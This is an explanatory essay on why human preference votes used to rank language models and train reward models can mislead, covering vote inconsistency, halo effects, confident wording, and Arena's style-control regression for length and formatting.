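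Data fit the model if the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, such as a program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. A developer can build a training set this way, but a voting site can't guarantee that its data meet this condition.

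*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes scores that don't depend on how often each pair is compared. It defines them as the best single-scale summary of the log-odds for all pairs, with every pair weighted equally. These scores have a clear meaning even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, though they are still only a summary.

The size of the gap between two scores is less meaningful than their order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way of building training data for reward models. A language model writes N answers, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a weaker one. In the simplest version, where the rejected answer is a separate random draw and the judge never errs, the reward model learns the right order, but the gaps depend on N. For example, if one answer is better than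 90% of the language model's output and another is better than 50%, the paper's formula implies that the reward model would give the first a 64% chance of beating the second if N is 2 and a 91% chance if N is 5.

Votes also show how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this, as *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarizes. When choices depend on something the data don't record, and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the fit ranks answers by their average chance of winning rather than by their average value to people. Suppose nine students and a nurse with a patient waiting all ask for the dose calculation. The students slightly prefer the friendly page with the wrong figure, while the nurse needs the correct one. The wrong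 answer wins nine votes to one, which gives it a 382-point lead, even if the harm to the patient far outweighs the students' enjoyment.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives two reasons a vote can be split. The two answers may be about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". A Bradley-Terry fit gives both kinds of pair a small gap. If half the nurses miss the wrong dose and choose B for its layout, the result looks the same as a toss-up between two correct answers.

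Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, and a majority gets every comparison right. With one set of numbers that fits the example, the votes look like this:

| Pair | Real gap in quality | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |

Voters easily see why B is better than C but often miss A's advantages over C. With 100 votes on each pair, B gets 128 wins and A gets 120. The fit therefore places B about 21 points above A, even though A beats B in direct votes.

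More votes of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Xing proves that the votes alone can't generally separate an answer's quality from how attentive voters were or from habits such as favoring the first answer. Even when nothing else interferes, halving voters' attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better.

Xing also found that Arena's votes depart from a single scale by more than chance would explain. Limited attention is one possible cause. Bakshi and colleagues point out that it predicts weaker preferences between models that are hard to tell apart, whereas they found stronger preferences between near-copies. But near-copies also tied more often, and some of those ties may come from voters who missed a difference.

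A good fit wouldn't show what the scores measure either. Xing shows that a consistent preference for a familiar format fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If voters favor one model's layout by the equivalent of 50 points against every opponent, that model's score will include those 50 points, and the scores will still predict votes accurately.

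## How consistent the votes are

Two votes on the same pair of answers can disagree for at least three reasons. Someone may change their mind, two people may want different things, or the answers may be so alike that people guess. All three appear as split votes in the totals, but only guesses and changes of mind tend to average out as more people vote.

### The same person, three days later

The direct way to check whether people change their minds is to ask them again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this using questions that participants had asked ChatGPT. A language model answered each question twice, once with notes about the person's life and tastes and once without. Participants compared the two answers to their own questions on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their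 earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), while guessing would give about 50%.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later | Most single votes a perfect predictor could match |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The last column comes from a short calculation. Assume that a person has a stable preference, that each vote matches it with the same probability p, and that the two votes are independent. The votes agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so

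p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8, so even someone who knew the person's stable preference perfectly would match only 80% of her votes. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which is more impressive when the highest achievable accuracy is 85% rather than 100%.

The 80% figure assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that people always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but a perfect predictor would match only 68% of single votes. If the votes are independent, the highest share that any predictor could match is between 68% and 80%.

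The second judgment may also not be independent of the first, because someone who remembers her first choice may simply repeat it. That would make votes look more stable than they are. But each of the 75 first judgments favored one answer over the other, so a person who said "about the same" the second time apparently counted as inconsistent without having switched sides. The researchers had also picked pairs with large differences in content, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs. The sample is small too. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way for 75 independent comparisons, and it is probably larger here because only ten people made them.

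*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines existing data for inconsistency. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbots, the median labeler gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can need different answers.

People may also fail to notice when someone else reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 paid labelers to choose between pairs of answers. Four times per labeler, Wu presented the rejected answer as the labeler's choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. The labelers missed the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped answer wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the labeler praised it as specific and accurate.

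The same thing happens with food. *What do I want?* (Jarrett, 2010) describes an experiment at a market stall in which people chose between two jams and were then given the one they had turned down, as if it were their choice, to taste again. Fewer than 20% noticed the switch, even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other grapefruit.

These experiments show that written justifications are poor evidence of why a labeler chose an answer. They don't prove that the original choices were random, because a labeler could have a real preference and still forget the wording of the answer she chose.

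### Differences between people

*DMoERM* (2024) puts agreement between labelers in early preference datasets at 60 to 75%. Inconsistent voting could produce this much disagreement even if labelers had the same tastes. If two people had the same preferences and each vote matched those preferences 80% of the time, they would agree on only 68% of pairs. One person voting twice on each pair would agree with herself equally often. To detect differences in taste, a researcher needs to know how often each person repeats her own choices.

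Agreement with a majority can be even more misleading. In *TASTE* (2026), panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, and the average designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. If all five had voted by coin toss, the figure would still be about 69%, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, from 1 to 5. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, they gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. But agreement between people was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that each person had a fairly stable idea of similar meaning that others didn't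 fully share.

Such personal habits can be much easier to see across many judgments than in one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. A program could identify which of the four was responsible 57.3% of the time from one example and 96.4% of the time from an average of fifty. Much of that accuracy could come from writing style, so the result doesn't show how much their preferences would differ.

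*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for differences among Arena's voters by comparing individual voters' rankings of the models with the ranking from everyone's votes. It covered 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times, and ranked the models from each person's votes alone. The average rank correlation between the personal rankings and the overall one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

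These correlations are weak evidence for Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, though the conclusion may be true. The average user asked 59 different questions and the data covered 20 models, so each model would appear in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. With so few votes per model, even people who agreed completely about the models would end up with quite different rankings.

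Bradley-Terry scores are especially erratic here. A model that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, whereas one vote can change an Elo rating by at most 32 points. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 0.04 and 0.43, since both figures come from the same votes.

A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves resemble each other more than they resemble other people's halves. It would also need to account for topics, because people who would agree about any given pair of answers can still produce different rankings if their mix of prompts differs.

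Sensory scientists usually divide consumers into groups instead of ranking products for one person at a time. *Tolerance for High Flavanol Cocoa Powder in Semisweet Chocolate* recruited 99 chocolate eaters, 53 who preferred milk chocolate and 46 who preferred dark. Everyone compared the same kinds of pairs, an ordinary sample and one with some of a different cocoa powder, so a difference between the groups can't be due to their tasting different chocolate.

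A voting site could group people by profession or by how they use chatbots, and would then have enough votes per group for a stable ranking. But it would have to show every group the same answers to separate differences in taste from differences in what people ask.

### Preferences between identical samples

People sometimes vote for one of two options even when the two don't differ. For *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003), Jeon, Kim and colleagues gave more than 2,000 people pairs of supposedly identical products, including potato chips. When the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, and the rest said they preferred one of the samples.

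Two chips from the same bag can differ a little, so a few of these preferences may have been real. But when the researchers put two or three "no preference" options on the form, the share of people choosing one of them rose to as much as 60%. The chips hadn't changed, so the form must have caused many of the preferences.

One likely reason is that asking people which sample they prefer implies that the samples differ. Position can also affect the choice. Wu cites an experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

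Researchers can try to screen out people who report such preferences. According to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this usually leaves only 20 to 35% of the sample. When the researchers changed the instructions and questions to counter the suggestion that a difference exists, they could keep 80 to 90% of it.

Guesses also make real preferences look weaker. If 40 of 100 tasters can tell two biscuits apart, and 32 of those 40 (80%) prefer A, the other 60 tasters still have to guess. Their guesses give A about 30 more votes, which brings its share of all the votes to about 62%.

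An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, recommends giving people the same pair twice and discarding those who switch. In many tests, according to the article, 60 to 80% of consumers can't tell the products apart. In 119 tests, the method found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed. But half of the people who guess will pick the same product twice by luck, so the method doesn't remove them.

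Sipos and colleagues note that ISO 5495 forbids a "no preference" option, though tasters may write in the comments that they guessed. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends the option because it makes the results easier to interpret.

A no-preference option is most useful alongside a control test with identical samples. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, compare statistical tests for this purpose. The share of people who state a preference between identical samples is called the identicality norm, and it can vary by type of product.

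Suppose 30% of people choose "no preference" between identical biscuits and the others split evenly, 35% to 35%. If two different biscuits get the same result, the vote gives no sign that anyone cares about the difference. If only 10% choose "no preference" and the others split 45% to 45%, the vote is still tied, but the drop in "no preference" answers suggests two groups with opposite tastes. A forced choice would give 50% to 50% in both cases.

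### Ties and controls for language models

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30 to 40% of votes in three arena datasets were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and objectivity of 3,000 of the prompts, and found that ties were over a third more likely for the easiest prompts, and also for the most objective ones. Two models that both divide 180 by 24 correctly may well tie, even if one is much better at harder problems.

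Ties depended very little on how close the two models' overall ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a stronger link with closeness, but measured closeness by how the decisive votes split between the two models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% across the subset of those pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The studies use different data and may count "both bad" votes differently, so their tie rates are hard to compare.

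A tie also doesn't show whether the voter saw any difference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether either idea was better, and a forced choice would have hidden this.

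Language model comparisons seem to rarely include pairs of identical answers as controls. Qiu and colleagues included some, but they asked about similarity rather than preference, and 46 of 48 judgments gave the identical pairs the highest similarity score. As those scores show, readers can see when two texts match word for word, so if a study copied the potato chip test exactly, they would know it was a test.

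A better control would pair two answers that the same model wrote separately to the same prompt. The share of ties would give a baseline for comparisons between different models. If the answer on the left won much more than half of the decisive votes, the site's operators would know that position was affecting people's choices.

These answers might still differ in ways that matter. One might give the nurse 7.5 ml and the other 8.5 ml, which would be a sensible reason to prefer one of them. This variation also makes it harder to test whether a voter is consistent. *Compare without Despair* (2024) has one person judge several pairs of answers from the same two models to the same prompt and measures whether she keeps favoring the same model. If she doesn't, it may be because the models' answers vary from pair to pair, even if her standards stay the same.

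To separate the sources of inconsistency, a site would need to show some pairs of responses to the same person again, show them to other people, and include pairs in which both responses come from the same model. Arena's public data allow little of this. Lee found that, among the most-compared pairs of models, over 99.9% of prompts had only one vote. A company with paid labelers could easily add all three controls.

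### Reliability and validity

Even a perfect measure of what people want will match their votes poorly if the votes are inconsistent. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the standard formula for this limit. If the reliability of people's ratings is r, a model that predicted the true values exactly would have a correlation of √r with those ratings.

The same rule gives the 80% limit for repeated votes. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, 68% agreement becomes 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, which converts back to 80% on the original scale.

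The formula is also a reason for caution about personal rankings. If a ranking based on a few dozen votes had a reliability of 0.2, its expected correlation with the overall ranking would be only about 0.45, even for a user who agreed with the overall ranking completely. Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between personal rankings and Elo ratings.

Averaging several people's judgments raises the limit on how well a model can predict them. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. The highest correlation a model could reach with the ratings was 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Most comparisons on a voting site get one vote, so the result for a single prompt is unreliable even when the overall ranking is reliable.

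Ranking models can still require many votes. By Lee's formula, detecting a 55% to 45% preference with 90% probability takes about 1,050 decisive votes. Detecting a 54% to 46% preference, the predicted split between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena, takes about 1,640.

Votes can be reliable without being valid. Someone who always chooses the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent if shown the same pairs again with the answers in the same order. Reversing the order would reveal that habit, but not a habit of always choosing the longer answer.

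People can also agree with one another and be wrong, as when a hundred nurses all choose the wrong dose. *DMoERM* reports that labelers agreed more about which text they preferred when they first scored five qualities, including readability and logic. The scoring may have helped them notice things they would have missed, or it may only have led them to weigh the same qualities.

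## How an overall impression distorts judgments of correctness

People who score several qualities of an answer may not judge each one separately. Someone who finds an answer friendly and well laid out may also rate it as accurate without checking its facts. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one striking property, influences ratings of other properties. Some researchers call it the "horn effect" when the impression is bad.

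A simple formula separates the two things that can go into a rating:

rating of a property = c × what the judge noticed about it + h × overall impression

There is no halo if h is zero. If the judge noticed nothing about the property, the rating depends only on the halo. For example, a nurse who doesn't calculate the dose has no evidence about whether 8.5 ml is right, so if a form asks her to rate answer B's accuracy, she can only use her overall impression of it.

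### Why a high correlation isn't enough

In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018) gave three grape juices to 540 regular grape juice drinkers, who scored the color, the taste and the juice overall on the nine-point liking scale. The correlation was 0.96 between taste and overall liking, 0.79 between color and overall liking, and 0.74 between color and taste. The researchers note that such high correlations are common in taste tests and attribute them to the halo effect.

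But people drink juice mostly for its taste, so taste and overall liking should be closely related even without a halo effect. The link between color and taste is more surprising, but the choice of juices can explain it. The researchers deliberately chose a good juice, a medium one and a poor one. The best averaged at least 7.3 on all three questions, and the worst no more than 3.9. If one juice has both a better color and a better taste than another, the color and taste scores will be correlated even if every taster judges the two separately.

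As a rough calculation, suppose the three juices average 7.5, 6.5 and 3.7 for both color and taste, and people's scores for any one juice have a standard deviation of 1.5. Even with no halo, the correlation between color and taste would be about 0.53, because the juices differ in their averages. A halo could account for some of the gap between 0.53 and the observed correlation, but so could some people scoring everything generously.

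Ratings of AI systems raise the same difficulty. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven audio models, and their ratings of response quality and task completion correlated at 0.793. This needn't be a halo effect, since good responses help people complete tasks. Ratings of how natural the conversation felt were much less correlated with the others, which suggests that people weren't simply repeating one overall mark.

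The effect of an overall impression is easier to see when two products are the same in the property people are rating. *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking* (Gurdian, Torrico and colleagues, 2021) tested two brands of cheese-flavored tortilla chips on 83 people. Machine tests showed no significant difference in the force needed to break the chips, and their labels listed similar amounts of sodium. People still gave one brand higher scores for both crunchiness and saltiness.

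Gurdian and colleagues suggest that people may have liked that brand more overall and rated it crunchier as a result, or that its brighter, less yellow color may have changed how they experienced the texture and the salt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the brands differed in other ingredients too. A clean test has to change one property without changing the one being rated.

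### Impressions that have no scale of their own

The rating form can also distort ratings. If a taster notices that a drink is sweet but the form asks only about fruitiness, she may give it a higher fruitiness score. Sensory scientists call this dumping, because people put an impression that has no scale of its own onto a scale meant for something else. *The scent of attraction and the smell of success* traces the idea to work by Clark and Lawless on sweetness and fruitiness, where adding a separate sweetness scale removed the effect.

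Training raters, a common safeguard, doesn't always work. Kappes, Schmidt and Lee (2006), in *Descriptive Analysis of Cola and Lemon/Lime Carbonated Beverages*, trained 12 panelists to rate soft drinks. They gave higher scores for bite, burn, carbonation and mouthcoating when the rating form covered only how the drinks felt in the mouth than when it also covered aroma, taste and afterfeel.

Dumping can change scores without changing how products compare. In *Dumping effects measured in cream cakes*, people rated the saltiness of nine cakes on forms with one, four or eight scales. The number of scales affected how salty people said the cakes were, but had no significant effect on the differences between cakes. The comparison isn't perfect, because untrained people used the single scale and people selected for tasting ability used the longer forms.

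A similar problem could arise if a form asked labelers only about accuracy. A labeler who found an answer rude would have nowhere to say so, and might lower its accuracy score instead. This might not change the comparison if both answers were equally rude, but if only one was, it could lose on accuracy because of its tone.

Dumping should be fairly easy to fix by adding a scale for tone, because the labeler already knows that rudeness isn't inaccuracy. The halo effect is harder to fix, because she may sincerely believe that the more pleasant answer is more accurate.

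### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, provided early controlled evidence of this problem in judgments of language models. They had four models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added human-written answers to the same prompts. One group of online workers rated each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought were important. A different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error:

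- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring a required format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the prompt, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score:

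overall score = a − w₁ × error₁ − w₂ × error₂ − … − w₁₀ × error₁₀

Each error counts as 1 if the workers marked it and 0 if they didn't, so each weight w is the number of points an answer loses for that error. The researchers used Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights and sets a weight to zero if it improves the predictions too little. Six errors had weights above zero. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

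The four types with zero weight each occurred in less than 1% of answers, so people may still mind them. With the standard form of the penalty, an error in 1% of answers would have to lower the score by about a full point before it got any weight. The penalty can't explain why factual errors weighed so little compared with refusals. The workers marked factual errors in about 6% of answers and refusals in only about 2%, so the penalty would have reduced the weight for refusals more.

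People may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. Anyone can spot a refusal, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or research. Workers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect, and 0.64 for factual errors. Different people gave the overall scores and marked the errors, and nobody had told those giving overall scores to look for errors.

### Answers to the wrong question

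To check whether workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written to a different prompt. Workers rated the mismatched answer lower than the other answer on the page more than 97% of the time.

When marking errors, workers were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A soup recipe, for example, is irrelevant to someone asking how to change a tire, but no less accurate. Workers still marked mismatched answers more often as factually wrong and more often as self-contradictory. They didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting.

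Some of the extra factual errors that workers reported could have come from a reasonable reading of the answers. If someone asks for a description of a toaster and the answer says "it boils 1.7 liters of water", that is false of the toaster, though it may be true of the kettle the model was describing. This explains the reports of self-contradiction less well, because self-contradiction depends only on what the answer says. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decided an answer was bad and then became more willing to believe it had other errors.

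The pattern suggests that the halo affects some ratings more than others. Repetition and refusal are easy to see, so the workers had less need to rely on their overall impression when rating them. In the formula, the halo has the most effect when the judge has noticed least about the property itself, as is often the case with correctness.

### Answers that sound sure of themselves

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the answers were by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other hidden instructions asked for simple or complex language. The experiment covered 1,500 answers, this time including some from Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with human feedback. Separate groups of workers rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

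The instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. After they left out refusals, the share of answers marked as containing a factual error was:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
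| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. If the researchers' figures are right, the workers marked errors in more than half as many cautious answers as they should have, but in less than a tenth as many assertive ones. The workers had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts.

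Judgments of inconsistency followed a similar pattern. Workers marked it in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers marked it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Complex language didn't have the same effect on judgments of fact. Workers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers' labels are a weak point. If the 300 answers were spread evenly, each row of the table has only about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also had a hypothesis about assertiveness and could see the tone of the answers they were checking. They acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The fall in the workers' own figures, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is based on more answers and is harder to attribute to chance.

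Across all the answers, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. These correlations don't show which rating influenced the other, or whether something else influenced both. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether people like assertive answers or see good answers as assertive.

The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model wrote in its cautious answer that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin. Its assertive answer gave a recipe for sloe gin. A person could prefer the assertive answer without being swayed by its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

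The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's scores were. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors made people give them more weight. But a halo effect could produce the same result, because a worker who disliked an answer might both score it low and mark more errors in it.

These models date from 2023, and current ones make different mistakes, so the error rates are limited evidence about models today. But the results are mainly about readers, who have changed much less. If the remaining errors are subtler, readers may have even less to judge by besides their overall impression.

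### Changing only the tone

Changing only a few words of a text is a cleaner way to test assertiveness. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote for moral judgments about a picture and a short description. They left some explanations unchanged, and in the others they removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

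The explanations were then edited to sound hedged, with words such as "might" and "possibly", or confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", or were left neutral. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error. Of those who read hedged wording, 50.4% said it did, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording.

These figures appear to include explanations with no inserted error. People reported errors in 15.5% of those, 39.4% of explanations with a missing step and more than 66% of explanations with the other two kinds of error, so the average for flawed explanations alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect seemed strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made people miss real errors.

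Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the system, though a broad halo effect should have raised both. Confident wording may instead have discouraged people from looking for problems, which would still be enough for a wrong answer to win a vote.

Participants who missed an error in a flawed explanation rated their agreement with the judgment at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 for flawless explanations. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30. People who agreed with the judgment may have looked less hard for errors, or finding an error may have made them agree less. Park and colleagues don't claim to know which came first.

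The experiment covered only moral judgments with pictures, and participants didn't choose between two answers. But it shows that Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertiveness wasn't just a result of models giving different information in different tones.

### Why separate ratings may not help

A natural response to the halo effect is to ask for several ratings instead of one. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this idea by having crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Some contained factual errors, while others were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Overall, answers with factual errors did better than ones that were too short or ungrammatical.

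Wu and Aji then had the judges compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, with an Elo ranking for each. This significantly improved the language models' judgments, especially on accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

If dumping had been the main problem, the extra scales should have helped, because a labeler who had been rewarding good grammar could now do so under "language" and judge accuracy on its own. But if she hasn't noticed an error, she can't take it into account even on a separate accuracy scale. She has to base her accuracy rating on something else, and her overall impression is the easiest thing to use. Her ratings on all three scales may then reflect that same impression.

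If the nurse knows that B's dose is wrong but likes its checklist, she can record both opinions on separate scales. But if she thinks the dose is right because the page looks carefully written, she will probably give B a high score for accuracy as well as for clarity.

This isn't conclusive evidence of a halo, since a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small improvement. The crowdworkers may also have been guessing about accuracy without being influenced by style. Guesses would be random, while a halo should raise the accuracy ratings of the more appealing answer. The experiments on assertiveness are better evidence because tone shifted people's judgments in a particular direction.

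Using different people for each scale would stop a person's clarity score from influencing her accuracy score, but she would still form an impression of the answer. In Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, different workers marked errors and rated assertiveness, yet those marking errors still found fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

### When confidence is a reasonable cue

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by other signs, and confidence may be a sensible one. If a doctor says she is certain about one diagnosis and unsure about another, a patient has good reason to trust the first more. The same would be true of a language model if its confident answers were more often correct.

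The evidence is mixed on whether a model's confident wording indicates a correct answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and express their confidence in words. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but about 15% of its strongly worded answers were still wrong. Two versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate however confident their wording was, and 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong.

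Numbers can be more informative than words. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a model attached a confidence level to each claim in a set of biographies. The average was 0.92 for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 0.83 for the five that it contradicted. A randomly chosen supported claim would have a higher confidence level than a contradicted one about 88% of the time, though this estimate is rough because there were only five contradicted claims. A reader who saw only the 0.83 would probably still take it as a sign that the claim was true.

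Higher confidence can even go with lower accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models judged which text a teenager had written, and three of them, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, showed this pattern. This was one unusual task, so it doesn't show that those models' confidence is misleading in general, but a voter has no easy way of knowing whether it is misleading on the task in front of her.

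Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely say how sure they are unless someone asks, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. People may therefore believe an answer such as "give 8.5 ml" even though it doesn't claim certainty.

People may also use how easy a text is to read as a cue to whether it is correct. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow print on a white background. They judged the black statements to be true more often than chance, regardless of whether the statements were true. Later experiments that varied visual contrast have had mixed results, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, though repeating a statement reliably makes people more likely to believe it.

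Clear prose may be a sign of care or expertise in a human writer, but it is a much weaker sign in a language model, because models write wrong answers fluently too. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment found grammar or spelling mistakes in only about 1% of answers, so correct grammar and spelling could hardly help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even when a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, judging by confidence can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 answers right. It sounds confident in 48 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and hedges in the rest. Its confident answers are right 86% of the time and its hedged answers 73% of the time, so its confidence is useful. Model B also gets 80 of 100 right but always sounds confident, so a rater who judges correctness by confidence would rank B above A even though they are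 equally accurate.

A voter who can't check the answers picks the confident one when only one sounds confident, and otherwise guesses. When A hedges, picking B is sensible, because B is right 80% of the time and A only 73%. When A is confident, A is the better choice, but the voter can't know that A's confidence is a better sign of correctness than B's, because the models' names are hidden. B therefore wins all 44 comparisons in which A hedges and about half of the other 56, or 72 in total. On Arena's scale, that would put B 164 points ahead of A, although the two are equally accurate.

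## Which features of an answer predict that it wins

Researchers can count the words, headings and bullet points in each answer and check whether winning answers tend to have more of them. The best-known method adds these counts to the Bradley-Terry regression used to rank the models, which also lets a ranking site estimate how the models would rank if their answers had similar length and formatting. There is no similarly simple count of how confident an answer sounds.

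### Style control, step by step

The method comes from *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 blog post by LMSYS. Chatbot Arena users had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS suspected that length and formatting were part of the reason.

In style control, a program first counts the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold phrases and list items in each answer. Suppose one of the nurse's two answers, A, has 50 tokens and no formatting, while the other, B, has 450 tokens, three headings, five bold phrases and an eight-item checklist.

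The program then calculates a relative difference for each feature:

(B − A) / (B + A)

For length, the difference divided by the sum is 400/500, or 0.8. LMSYS divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens hardly matter when added to an answer of 500 but double an answer of 20. The formula gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. It is cruder for formatting, because if one answer has no headings, the result is 1 whether the other has one heading or twenty.

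Next, the program rescales each difference so that 1 means one standard deviation across all the votes. If relative differences in length have a standard deviation of 0.4, B's lead of 0.8 becomes 2.

Finally, each feature gets its own column in the regression:

log-odds that B wins = s_B − s_A + g₁ × length + g₂ × headings + g₃ × bold + g₄ × lists

The regression estimates the models' scores and the four coefficients, g₁ to g₄, together. The scores now predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

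The regression can separate length from a model's general appeal only because each model's answers vary in length. If voters choose a model more often when it writes more than its opponent, the length coefficient goes up. If one model always wrote twice as much as another, votes between those two couldn't show whether people liked the length or something else about the model.

### What Arena's votes showed in 2024

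LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone. These are the coefficients:

| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent has a 56% chance of winning. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, where only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. The nurse's answer B, which is two standard deviations longer, would gain about 87 points from its length, or a 62% chance of winning, leaving the dose aside.

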